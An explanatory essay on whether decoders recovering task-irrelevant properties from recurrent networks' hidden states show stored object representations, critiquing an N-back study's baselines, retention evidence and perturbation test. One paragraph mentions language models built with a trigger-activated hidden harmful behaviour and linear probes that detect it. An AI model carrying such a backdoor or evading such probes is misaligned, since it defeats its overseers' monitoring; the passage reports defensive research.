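# Decoding task-irrelevant information from recurrent networks: what it shows about stored object representations

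## Recurrent networks, decoders and what is at issue

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. To find out what that vector contains, researchers often train a second, much simpler model, called a decoder or probe, to predict some property of the input from it. The decoder often succeeds even when the property is irrelevant to the network's task. For example, if a network is trained only to classify whether two objects are of the same kind, a decoder may still be able to recover each object's position on the screen from the hidden state.

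In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) concluded from results of this sort that recurrent networks maintain a full representation of objects, whichever properties the task requires. The inference from "a decoder can recover the location" to "the network stores the object" depends on several separate claims, and an experiment can support one without settling the others.

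### The recurrent update and the readout

At step t the network combines the new input x(t) with the hidden state from the step before:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of biases, and f is a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which acts on each unit separately. Training sets W, U and b, and afterwards they stay the same at every step. If the state starts at zero, two steps written out in full look like this:

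h(2) = f(W f(U x(1) + b) + U x(2) + b)

The first input reaches h(2) only after being multiplied by W and squashed a second time, and it is mixed with the input from step 2. For almost any W, even an untrained one, h(2) will normally contain some trace of the first input.

The network's answer comes from its readout, a further set of weights:

y(t) = W_out h(t) + b_out

The output y(t) has one number for each possible response, and the largest determines the network's response. Training compares y(t) with the correct answer and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The hidden state h(t) affects the error only through the outputs, so two networks with very different hidden states can score equally well, and we can't tell from a perfect score what else h(t) contains.

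The plain, or "vanilla", network computes its whole state afresh at every step and so overwrites the old one, as Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) instead blends the old value with a candidate new value, h̃(t): h(t) = (1−z) h(t−1) + z h̃(t). The network computes the gate z, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit at each step, and when z is near 0 the old value stays almost unchanged. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has gates, but it holds its lasting content in a second vector, the cell state, and exposes only a gated part of that as the hidden state. Anyone who decodes from an LSTM therefore has to specify which vector the decoder reads.

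### The N-back task

The N-back task is a psychological test of working memory. The subject sees a series of items and reports, for each one, whether it matches the item n places earlier. Lei and colleagues gave the task to networks, using images of three-dimensional objects. The objects came from four categories, with two individual objects (identities) in each, and could appear in four locations. The match could be in location, category or identity, and n could be 1, 2 or 3, which makes nine tasks.

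An invented sequence shows how they differ. All three right-hand columns give the correct answer for n = 2.

| Step | Object | Location | Category task | Identity task | Location task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chair A | top left | no action | no action | no action |
| 2 | car B | bottom right | no action | no action | no action |
| 3 | chair B | bottom left | match | non-match | non-match |
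| 4 | lamp A | bottom right | non-match | non-match | match |
| 5 | chair B | top left | match | match | non-match |

In the 2-back category task, only each object's category (chair, car or lamp) matters. Which chair appeared and where it stood are irrelevant, and a network that compared locations would get all three answers wrong. The network's state must also hold information about several objects at once. When the second chair appears at step 3, the network must use the category from step 1 to answer, keep the category from step 2 for its answer at step 4, and store the new object's category for step 5.

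### What a linear decoder does

To build a decoder for location, a researcher runs the trained network, unchanged, on many sequences and records the hidden state h at a chosen step together with the object's true location. A linear decoder has a vector w of weights, one for each hidden unit, and a single bias b (unrelated to the b in the network's update). It computes w·h + b and makes its prediction from the sign of the result. Suppose the network has two units, the decoder for "bottom left" has w = (1, 2) and b = −0.1, and the state is h = (0.8, −0.3). The sum is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is positive, so the prediction is "bottom left". Geometrically, the decoder divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, with one answer on each side. For a property with several values, the researcher can fit several such decoders, each separating one value from all the rest, as Lei and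 colleagues did.

The decoder is usually kept this simple because the network itself could compute a weighted sum. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out that when a linear decoder succeeds on brain activity, a downstream neuron with enough of the same inputs could read out the same information. In a recurrent network, the readout is itself a weighted sum of the hidden units. A more flexible decoder may succeed where the linear one fails, but then it is harder to tell how much of the computation the decoder did.

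A decoder with hundreds of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples even if the states carry no information about the property, so only its accuracy on held-out data is evidence that they do. Lei and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted the decoder on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. The choice of held-out data also matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that tells one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. Success on new recordings of the same two pictures shows that the pictures evoke different activity, which would be true even in the retina. To show that the activity separates cats from dogs, the decoder has to succeed on animals that were not in its training set.

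The decoder's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, imagines a decoder that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. With four equally frequent locations, random guessing gives 25 per cent. Unless the researcher balances the two classes first, a decoder that only separates "bottom left" from "anywhere else" reaches 75 per cent by always answering "anywhere else", and with eight identities the same strategy gives 87.5 per cent.

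Correlated properties make it even harder to show which property is represented. Someone who knows only that the object was a chair can name the right one of eight identities half the time. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the general problem with apples. If red apples tend to be ripe, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness until someone varies the two separately.

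A decoder's failure is also ambiguous. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes linear probes on the LSTM of a drone-flying agent after an outside override has interrupted it. The paper notes that a probe fitted to uninterrupted flights may do worse after an override because the network has lost the information or now encodes it differently. The same ambiguity arises whenever a decoder fitted at one time step fails at another.

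### Always irrelevant and currently irrelevant

"Task-irrelevant" covers two quite different situations. Take a network that has only ever trained on the 2-back category task. Location is always irrelevant to it: no task in its training, at any moment, required the location of anything. Now take a network that has trained on all nine tasks and is doing a category trial. Location is only currently irrelevant, because on other trials the same weights have to solve the location task. Finding location in this second network's state is less surprising, since training had a reason to build the machinery that carries it. (The angle from which the viewer sees the chair would be always irrelevant even here, because none of the nine tasks asks about it.)

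A property can also be temporarily irrelevant within a single task. In *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory*, Wan, Menendez and Postle (2022) trained small LSTMs on a 2-back task with six stimuli and tracked how the networks represented each item over time. When an item arrives, it serves as the probe, which the network compares with the item two places back. The item is irrelevant to the next comparison, but the network needs it for the one after that, and then no longer needs it. During the intervening comparison, the networks still represented the item, but in a different format.

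The networks Wan and colleagues studied had to retain the information during the wait to answer two steps later, so its decodability during that time is close to a requirement of the task. Lei and colleagues gave the nine-task network a code for the current task along with the images, so on a category trial it could in principle discard the location without performing worse. The finding that the location can still be decoded therefore needs an explanation.

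### Five claims

Suppose a decoder recovers the location of the first chair, "top left", from a network trained only on the 2-back category task. At least five claims are then at issue.

1. The location is decodable: a stated kind of decoder predicts it from the hidden state, on held-out data, better than a stated baseline. This can hold without retention, because while the chair is still in the input its location reaches the state through U, and it may be gone one step later.
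2. The location is retained: a decoder can still recover it after the chair has gone and other objects have arrived. This can hold even if training had no part in it, because an untrained W also carries old inputs forward.
3. Training caused the network to keep the location. This can hold without any bound object, because training might preserve "something stood top left" and "a chair appeared" with nothing to tie the two together.
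4. The location belongs to a bound object, meaning that the state also carries the information that it was the chair that stood top left. This can hold without use, because the rest of the network may be insensitive to that part of the state.
5. The network uses the location: its own later computation depends on it when it performs the task.

A full object representation here means a state that keeps all the properties under study and binds them as belonging to one object. The need for binding becomes clear with two objects. Without it, a chair at the top left and a car at the bottom right can't be distinguished from a car at the top left and a chair at the bottom right, because both scenes contain the same categories and locations.

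The later claims do not always imply the earlier ones. In the category task, for example, the network certainly uses the category, but it can do so without binding category to location. The third claim does not imply the fifth either, since training can leave by-products that the network does not use. The five claims are ordered roughly by how hard the evidence tends to be to get. The first two need only recordings from the network, the third needs a comparison with untrained or differently trained networks, and the fifth needs an experiment that changes the network's state and measures the effect.

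The readout equation gives a concrete example of the gap between the fifth claim and those before it. Let d be a direction in the space of hidden states for which W_out d = 0. Moving h(t) along d then does not change the output at step t, even if a decoder can read the location accurately from that direction. The recurrent update may still turn the change into one that affects later outputs, so a test of use has to follow it through later steps. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a pattern that nothing downstream uses should be called a "representation".

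### Why interpretability researchers care

Decoders are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what AI models learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Belinkov traces their use on recurrent networks to 2016, when Shi, Padhi and Knight classified the hidden states of a translation system by grammatical properties. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained GRUs to work out nested sums, then used decoders to test hypotheses about what the networks kept track of at each step. The method is still used on much larger systems. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) investigates why Mamba, a language model with a recurrent state, fails to retrieve facts from earlier in a text. The decoders recovered the target fact less well in the variant of the data where the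 model answered less well, and the paper concludes that the problem is in storing the fact rather than reading it out. Decoders suit this argument because it is about what the network retains.

Other questions, such as whether an agent plans, need more evidence than decoding alone. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes on its cell state predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and they did far better than probes on the raw board. To show that the agent plans, the researchers also altered the decoded plans inside the network and showed that its behaviour changed accordingly.

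Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make much the same distinction. They accept probes as evidence that a model encodes a property but not, on their own, as evidence that the model uses it, since a state can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing. The weaker claim is enough for monitoring in one case they describe. Some researchers build language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on, and simple linear probes can tell triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. But a proposal to make a model safe by deleting the decoded direction relies on the fifth claim, which the probe's accuracy does not establish.

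## The N-back experiment behind the full-object claim

Most earlier network models of working memory received abstract inputs that represented each property separately, such as one unit that switches on for "red" and another for "green". Lei and colleagues instead used pictures, in which an object's location, category and identity are mixed across thousands of values. They wanted to know which of these properties a network keeps when its task needs only one.

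### From picture to response

Each of their models has two stages. The first is ResNet50, an image-recognition network that had already learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. A small trainable layer compresses its output to suit the size of the recurrent network. A further trainable layer combines the compressed picture, e(t), with a six-digit code for the current task, k. Three of the digits mark the property to compare and three mark n. The result is the input x(t) to the recurrent network:

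x(t) = LN(A e(t) + C k + c)

A and C are weight matrices, c is a vector of biases, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the values to a standard mean and spread. The second stage is a vanilla recurrent network with 512 units, or a GRU or LSTM with 256 units. The researchers chose these sizes to make the architectures comparable in performance and number of parameters. A final layer turns the hidden state into one of three responses: match, non-match or no action.

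Each trial consists of six pictures in a row, rendered from three-dimensional models in the ShapeNet library. The test pictures show the objects from angles not used in training, so a network can't succeed by memorising pictures. All the networks scored above 95 per cent on the training set and above 90 per cent with the new angles. They did substantially worse with new identities, such as a third chair. Lei and colleagues did not analyse how the hidden states represent these unfamiliar objects, so their conclusions about objects cover only the eight in the training set.

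Decoders fitted to ResNet50's activity recovered category and location with 100 per cent accuracy and identity with 99.57 per cent. If one of these properties is missing from the hidden state, it must therefore have been lost in the layers trained on the N-back task.

The researchers trained each architecture in three ways. Some networks learned a single task, such as 1-back location. Others learned all three properties at one value of n, so the same network did 1-back location, 1-back category and 1-back identity on different trials. The third group learned all nine tasks. Here, "multi-feature" refers to both groups that learned all three properties.

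### The headline result

Lei and colleagues fitted decoders for each property to the hidden states from the first step of each trial. The decoders recovered the task-relevant property in every network. Task-irrelevant properties were "not generally well-preserved" in the single-feature networks, but the decoders recovered them with more than 85 per cent accuracy in the multi-feature networks. The pattern was the same in all three architectures. Lei and colleagues infer that all the networks "maintained a full representation of objects", regardless of which properties the task required.

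The claim that networks encode all of an object's properties is hard to reconcile with the results from the single-feature networks. A network trained only on 1-back category never needs location, and such networks mostly failed to retain properties they never needed. The multi-feature networks did retain properties that were irrelevant to the current task, but they needed those properties on other trials. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that networks trained to use all three properties still encode all three when the current task requires only one.

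The architecture makes this less surprising. In the equation for x(t), the task code adds the same vector, C k, for every picture in a trial, so it can't remove the differences between a chair at the top left and a chair at the bottom right. Layer normalisation rescales those differences but normally doesn't remove them. To suppress location on category trials, the network would have to act later in the computation, perhaps by pushing the units that carry location to the flat ends of the squashing function, or by closing gates. It could learn to do this, but training would push it to do so only if location interfered with the correct answer.

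The comparison between the training groups still gives some evidence for the third of the five claims, that training caused the network to keep a property. All the networks received the same nearly perfect information from ResNet50, but what they kept depended on which tasks they had learned. Telling whether multi-feature training adds the information or single-feature training removes it would require a comparison with untrained networks.

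### Encoding and retention

The first step of a trial is also the moment when the first object is on the screen. If the hidden state starts at zero, as it usually does, the update for a vanilla network reduces to

h(1) = f(U x(1) + b)

The recurrent matrix W has no effect at this point because it multiplies only zeros, and the network hasn't had to remember anything yet. If a decoder succeeds here, it shows that the property got through the input layers, but a decoder could also succeed on a network with no memory. The headline figure is therefore evidence that the irrelevant properties are decodable, not about whether the network retains them.

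The researchers describe the finding as consistent across time points and cite an appendix figure for the later steps. The figure covers one example network, a GRU trained on all nine tasks. They fitted new decoders at each step, separately for relevant and irrelevant properties, and plotted the decoders' accuracy averaged over the values of each property. According to the caption, the network represented both kinds of property well "at their corresponding encoding times", meaning the step at which each object appears, but it encoded the relevant properties more robustly and separated them more distinctly.

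This extends the main result from the first object to later ones, which arrive when the state is already carrying other objects. But each object is still on the screen at its own encoding time. Testing retention requires measuring how well a decoder recovers a task-irrelevant property after the object has gone, such as the first chair's location two steps later on a trial where only categories matter. The caption doesn't include that measurement.

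One sentence in the appendix seems to address the gap, but it is too vague to support the claim about retention. It gives a cross-validated accuracy of at least 85 per cent for all the classifiers, which include those trained to decode the properties of earlier objects from later states. Taken literally, this covers irrelevant properties in memory. But it also covers irrelevant properties in the single-feature networks, and the main text describes those properties as poorly preserved, so the sentence probably refers to a narrower set of classifiers.

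### How high is 85 per cent?

One-versus-rest decoders have high baselines. If the values are equally frequent, a decoder that always answers "the rest" scores 75 per cent for location or category and 87.5 per cent for identity. For identity, a decoder can therefore exceed the 85 per cent criterion with no information about the object.

For location, 85 per cent accuracy shows that there is some information, but perhaps not much. Suppose a decoder never mistakes another location for "bottom left" but detects only 40 per cent of the objects there. Its accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85, which meets the criterion.

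These figures apply if the values appeared in the decoders' data at their natural frequencies. If the researchers balanced the classes, so that half the examples were "bottom left" and half were anything else, a constant answer would score only 50 per cent, and 85 per cent would be much more impressive. The decoder that finds 40 per cent of its targets would drop to 70 per cent. The paper does not state whether the researchers balanced the classes. The decoders were built with scikit-learn, a standard software library whose support vector classifier does not correct for unequal classes by default.

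At natural frequencies, a reasonably fitted identity decoder should score about 87.5 per cent even on states that contain no information about identity. So if decoding accuracy for identity fell clearly below 85 per cent in the single-feature networks, the classes were probably balanced. But the paper's statement that irrelevant properties were "not generally" well preserved may not apply to identity, so this is only weak, indirect evidence.

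Even a balanced test would not make the criterion valid for identity, because identity and category overlap. Suppose a decoder for chair A can detect only whether an object is a chair, and labels every chair "chair A". In a balanced test, half the examples are chair A, and the decoder gets all of these right. The other half is spread evenly over the remaining seven identities, and the decoder is wrong only about chair B, which makes up one seventh of that half. Its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 6/7, or about 92.9 per cent, even though it cannot tell the two chairs apart.

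| Decoder for one value of | What it has to go on | Natural frequencies | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | nothing | 75% | 50% |
| Category | nothing | 75% | 50% |
| Identity | nothing | 87.5% | 50% |
| Identity | the category only | 87.5% | 92.9% |

On category trials, an identity decoder can pass the 85 per cent criterion using only category information, which the task requires. To show that the network distinguishes the two chairs, the researchers would have to test a decoder on chairs alone, where category information gives only 50 per cent accuracy.

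The overlap also matters in the other direction, because an object's identity determines its category: identifying chair A means identifying a chair. On identity trials, category is therefore irrelevant only in the sense that the instructions don't mention it, and a decoder that finds it has found part of the relevant information. The study's clearest evidence comes from the remaining combinations, where neither property can substitute for the other: location on category and identity trials, and category on location trials.

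"Full" is also a strong word for three properties, all of which the multi-feature networks had to learn. Lei and colleagues did not decode the viewing angle. In an additional experiment they placed the objects on textured backgrounds, but they did not report decoding the texture. Decoding either property would have been a better test of whether networks store whole objects, because none of the nine tasks required it. Training may well discourage networks from storing the viewing angle in particular, since they have to give the same answer about a chair from every side.

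### Does the code depend on the task?

If a network stored a full object and used it as each task required, one might expect the stored representation to be much the same across tasks. Lei and colleagues tested something close to this by fitting a decoder to the states of a nine-task network during one task and applying it, unchanged, during another. For example, a decoder fitted to read location on location trials would be used to read location on category trials.

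The decoders transferred well in the vanilla networks but poorly in the GRUs and LSTMs. The researchers conclude that the vanilla networks encode each property in a subspace (a set of directions in the space of hidden states) that the tasks share. For the LSTM, they tested both the hidden state and the cell state. The same contrast between vanilla and gated networks appeared when they added 4-back tasks, textured backgrounds, or a larger set of objects with eight categories and four identities in each.

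The gated networks thus encode location on both kinds of trial, but a decoder that works for one kind doesn't work for the other. This is evidence against a single object representation that is used in every task, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that the information is always present in some form.

However, a decoder may fail to transfer simply because the task code shifts the whole cloud of hidden states. If the shift has a component along the decoder's weight vector w, states can end up on the wrong side of the boundary even though "bottom left" and "top left" still differ in the same direction. Keeping w and refitting only the bias b on the new task would show how much of the failure comes from a shift and how much from a change of direction. Lei and colleagues describe testing the decoders without refitting them, so either "task-specific subspaces" or a shift could explain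 their result.

### Chronological memory subspaces

In a 3-back task, the network has to keep several objects distinct in memory while new ones arrive. Lei and colleagues compared three ways it might do this.

- Under the slot hypothesis, each object goes into its own subspace and stays there until the network needs it.
- Under the chronological hypothesis, the subspaces correspond to age. There is one for the object that has just arrived, another for the object from one step ago, and so on, and each object's code moves along as it gets older.
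- Under the stimulus-specific hypothesis, codes also change with age, but each object in the sequence follows a route of its own.

To test for slots, the researchers fitted a decoder at the step when an object arrived and applied it at later steps. If the object stayed in its slot, the decoder would keep working, but it did not generalise well, which is evidence against fixed slots. They then fitted a decoder to one object at its arrival and applied it to other objects at *their* arrivals. Accuracy was almost identical to that on the original object, so newly arrived objects share a format wherever they come in the sequence. This favours the chronological hypothesis over the stimulus-specific one.

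In the multi-feature networks, the decoder from the arrival step became more accurate again at recall, when the network compares the old object with the new one. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that the old object's code partly returns to its original format, which would make sense if the network compares two objects more easily when their codes share a format.

The rise in accuracy at recall could also come from the new object, because the arrival decoder works on whatever object has just arrived. On match trials the new object shares the relevant property with the old one, so a decoder that reads only the new object gets the old one right as well. If matches are more frequent than chance, as they usually are in N-back experiments, accuracy will rise at recall without any change in the old object's code. However, the same rise should then appear in the single-feature networks, and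 the paper reports it only for the multi-feature ones. Testing the decoder on non-match trials alone would decide between the two explanations.

To describe how the codes change with age, the researchers used orthogonal Procrustes analysis, a method for finding the rotation that best lays one shape over another. For location, the procedure goes like this:

1. Fit the four one-versus-rest decoders at one step. Their weight vectors are the corners of a shape in the space of hidden states.
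2. Fit four more at a later step, for the same object. These give a second shape.
3. Centre both shapes and scale them to the same size.
4. Find the rotation matrix R that brings the first shape closest to the second.
5. Rotate the first set of decoders by R, undo the centring and scaling, and measure how accurately the rotated decoders classify the later states.

The rotated decoders did nearly as well as the freshly fitted ones, and the paper concludes that the network's transformation preserves the structure of the code. However, the method itself accounts for some of this success. If the four locations are about equally easy to separate, the four weight vectors form nearly a regular tetrahedron at every step, and in 256 dimensions a rotation can always align one regular tetrahedron with another. A good fit then shows only that the values stay about equally separable.

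The researchers then ran a harder test, in which they took the rotation from one case and used it in another. A rotation that describes how the first object's code changes as it ages also worked for later objects at the same age, but the rotation for one step of an object's storage did not work for the next step. So the change depends on how old the item is and hardly at all on which item it is, as one would expect from chronological subspaces.

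*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes recall differently, based on the measured curvature of the surface on which a network's states lie. In recurrent networks trained to store a sequence of stimuli, this surface is a torus during the delay, with one dimension per stored item, and recalling an item requires the network to warp it. A rigid rotation leaves curvature unchanged, so the two descriptions can't both hold for the whole set of states. But Lei and colleagues rotated only the decoders' weight vectors, which could rotate while the states around them bend, so the two findings needn't conflict.

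Lei and colleagues say their result supports "resource" models of human memory, in which all items share a flexible capacity, over "slot" models, which have a fixed number of separate places. They acknowledge that their subspaces are slot-like, with information passing from one to the next. The support for resource models is indirect because their decoders measure where the information is and how its format changes, but not how much capacity each item takes from the others.

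The cross-time analyses matter for the full-object claim because they are the part of the study that deals with memory. For the arrival decoder, the paper plots the example of identity during identity tasks, where identity is relevant. The methods section describes repeating the Procrustes procedure for every property in all tasks, which should include location on category trials. If those location decoders worked at later steps, the network retained the irrelevant location. But the reported results combine the tasks, so a high average could come from the relevant properties. Splitting the same accuracies by relevance and by the object's age would show whether irrelevant properties were retained, without a new experiment.

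### The perturbation test

Lei and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. They fitted decoders to separate two values of a property, using trials with the same correct action. They then moved the hidden state during the first object by varying distances along the decoder's weight vector and let the network continue with the second object. If the network uses this direction to compare the two objects, its response should change.

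The probability of a "match" response dropped significantly as the states crossed the decoder's boundary. The paper concludes that the network uses the subspace the decoder found.

However, the probability of "no action" rose in place of "match", although "no action" is correct only at the start of a sequence, before there is anything to compare. The probability of "non-match" stayed about the same on average and became more variable. This is unexpected, because if the perturbation had changed the remembered location from "top left" to "bottom right", the network should have compared the second object with the wrong location and answered "non-match". The perturbation may have damaged the network's information about where it was in the trial, or moved the state so far from its usual range that the network no longer treated the step as a comparison. The test shows that the response is sensitive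 to the direction, but it is weaker evidence that the network reads the object's property from it. The paper also describes no comparison with equally large moves in random directions, which would show how much of the effect any disturbance produces.

The test covered only task-relevant properties. A network doing a location task must use location somehow, but the experiment did not test whether location affects anything on a category trial, where it is irrelevant.

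### A reversed finding

The same researchers presented an early version as a poster four months before the full paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. The poster's abstract, *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in models of working memory* (Lei, Ito and Bashivan, 2024), used the same 85 per cent criterion and drew the same conclusion about irrelevant properties, that the networks retained "a complete picture of the object representation". The two versions contradict each other about the decoders' weight vectors. The abstract reports that these are *more* orthogonal (closer to being at right angles) in the recurrent network than in ResNet50, as the researchers had expected. The full paper reports that they are slightly *less* orthogonal, and calls this surprising.

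The two versions use the same tasks, architectures and network sizes, so their opposite conclusions may come from how they measure orthogonality. Both describe the measure as the distance between the matrix of cosines and the identity matrix. By that definition, perpendicular vectors score 0, and a low score means a more orthogonal code. The full paper adds a formula that averages 1 − |cos θ| over all pairs of vectors, where θ is the angle between them. With this formula, perpendicular vectors score 1, and a low score means a *less* orthogonal code. If the recurrent networks scored lower than ResNet50 in both versions, this change would be enough to reverse the conclusion. This is a conjecture, and the researchers may equally have retrained the networks or corrected an error.

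The full-object claim doesn't depend on which version is right, because a decoder can recover two properties whose directions are not perpendicular. The full paper suggests that the less orthogonal code may be more efficient because it takes up fewer dimensions. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* addresses this question theoretically. It starts from the known result that networks with more features than units represent the features non-orthogonally, and argues that having to remember over time puts similar pressure on recurrent networks.

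### Later work

A direct replication of the result about irrelevant properties does not seem to have appeared. When the paper came out, Lei and colleagues had not released their code and planned to do so later. In July 2026 the bibliography site ML Anthology listed no follow-up among Lei's publications. The other two entries are versions of a paper on iWISDM, the software that generated the trials. The extra experiments with 4-back tasks, textured backgrounds and more objects are the nearest thing to a repetition, and they concern the rotations and the transfer between tasks. (With 32 identities, incidentally, a decoder that always answers "the rest" would be right 96.9 per cent of the time.)

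Lei and colleagues suggested that brain recordings could show whether gated or vanilla networks are the better model of human memory. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Hierarchical Representational Transformations of Working Memory in Humans and Machines*. They scanned the brains of people doing a 1-back task with natural scenes, and trained vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs on the same task. In people, the representations changed a great deal between encoding and retrieval in early visual areas, through rotation and other changes, and were more stable in prefrontal areas. The gated networks reproduced this gradient better than the vanilla ones, provided that the image-recognition stage had learned from labelled pictures. So the networks in which Lei and colleagues found task-specific codes also resemble the brain more closely, at least on this measure. The poster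 does not report whether people or networks keep properties that the task doesn't need.

*Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory* addresses that question more closely. Its networks learned to remember the orientation of a stimulus and to sort orientations into categories. The researchers compared two versions that differed only in their output layer, which explicitly required one version, but not the other, to preserve the stimulus itself. They report that the modelling reproduced the differences in stimulus representation they had found in human frontal cortex. By contrast, the multi-feature networks of Lei and colleagues always had to preserve every property, because each was the answer to some task.

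## Arguments for and against inferring representation from decoding

The inference from "a linear decoder recovers the location" to "the network represents the location" is much older than the N-back study. Neuroscientists have made this kind of inference from brain recordings since at least 2005, and most of the arguments about it concern brains. Those arguments also apply to recurrent networks, though not all equally well.

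### Why decoding looks like evidence of representation

Success on held-out data shows that the hidden state carries information about the property, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how to put a number on it. Let Z be the location and h the hidden state. The mutual information between them is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the location before observing the state, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally frequent locations, H(Z) is 2 bits. H(Z|h) is hard to measure directly when the state has 256 dimensions, but a decoder that outputs probabilities gives an upper bound. The decoder's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct location, and on new examples this can't be lower than H(Z|h), apart from sampling error. If the loss is 0.5 bits, the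 state itself carries at least 1.5 bits about the location, and may carry more that the decoder fails to extract.

Defenders of the inference usually add a point about format. The eye's output already contains everything the visual system will ever know about a scene, so what the later stages contribute must be a more convenient arrangement of it. On this view a linear decoder tests the arrangement, since it computes only a weighted sum, as a single downstream unit could. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reconstruct the whole argument, which they go on to reject:

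1. If a decoder can tell apart the activity patterns from two conditions, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it from their activity.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to that function.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its signals.
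5. So if a linear classifier can decode the information, that is good evidence that the patterns represent it.

In one respect, the fourth step suits recurrent networks better than brains, because an N-back network is built with a linear readout, whereas neuroscientists have to assume that the brain has one.

Some empirical evidence also supports the inference. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that the easier it is to extract a property from a language model, the more the model's predictions tend to agree with that property. But he also cites Tamkin and colleagues, who found that the features on which probes do well are not always the ones that matter when a model is trained further on the same property.

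Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe perhaps the most defensible form of the inference, which is that if information is present, relevant to the task and easy to decode, the system probably uses it. They call this assumption reasonable but not always justified. Task-irrelevant information does not meet the relevance condition, so it is much less clear why we should expect a network to use the location of a chair when that location is irrelevant to its task.

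### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues use the name "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They argue that the dictum is false, and not only for the familiar philosophical reason that representing takes more than carrying information. Even if information did fix what a state represents, they argue, we usually don't know *which* information a decoder has picked up.

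Their main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, where neuroscientists understand fairly well how neurons encode the orientation of an edge. Decoders can read orientation from brain scans of this area, but it is unclear why. Each point in a typical scan averages activity over a volume more than two millimetres across, which is wider than the columns of cells that encode orientation. The decoder may rely on uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias in the map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. At least some of these would be accidents of how the data were collected.

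In one study, decoders identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ specialises in motion and fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to it. The area with the best decoding therefore isn't necessarily the one that represents the information. Decoders can also miss information that an area does represent. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that the anterior face patches strongly represent face identity, yet decoders applied to scans of the same areas could not recover it.

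Neuroscientists distrust non-linear decoders because these can extract information that the brain couldn't. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too. A linear classifier will use any combination of inputs that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that combination.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that when decoded information also predicts behaviour, this is some evidence that the brain uses it, but they don't think it is enough to rescue the dictum. Williams and colleagues, for example, could decode the category of a shape from two visual areas, but decoding was better on trials that people got right in only one of them. Even where decoding does predict behaviour, an area may carry information that is correlated with what the brain uses without being its source. V1 activity, for instance, can predict whether someone sees a visual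 illusion because early processing influences the later processing that determines what they see.

Ritchie and colleagues propose to repair the inference from decoding to representation by connecting decoding to behaviour through a psychological model. Psychologists can arrange stimuli in a space according to how similar people judge them to be, then predict choices or reaction times from the distances. If distances between brain patterns predict the same behaviour, the format of the information, and not just its presence, helps explain that behaviour. In two studies they cite, people categorised an object faster when its brain pattern lay further from the decoder's boundary, as the standard model of such decisions predicts. They present this as a way forward and don't claim that it settles what the brain represents.

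The problems with brain scans don't apply to a recurrent network, because a researcher can record every unit exactly. But a decoder can still use information that the network itself doesn't use. A decoder fitted to a 256-unit state can choose any direction in 256 dimensions, and its training never takes the network's own weights into account. The result also depends on how the labels are defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate when they labelled pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent accurate when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Someone who tried only the first pair would have concluded that the network had no good linear code for the board.

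This repair is harder to apply to an N-back network, which has no reaction times. The network does give a probability to each response, so one could check whether it gives its chosen response a higher probability for objects further from a decoder's boundary. This would be a sensible test when decoding category on category trials. When decoding location on category trials, the test has nothing to predict if the network does the task perfectly, because its answers don't vary with location. If the probabilities did vary with location, that would suggest that the irrelevant property was affecting the decision.

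### Decoding from the retina

There is a more general reason to doubt that information is enough. Suppose one stage of a system, h₂, is computed from an earlier stage, h₁, alone. Then for any property Y of the input,

I(Y;h₂) ≤ I(Y;h₁)

The data processing inequality implies that h₂ can't carry more information about Y than h₁ does. Once we know h₁, h₂ adds no information about Y, so the two together carry exactly as much as h₁ alone, and h₂ alone can't carry more than the two together.

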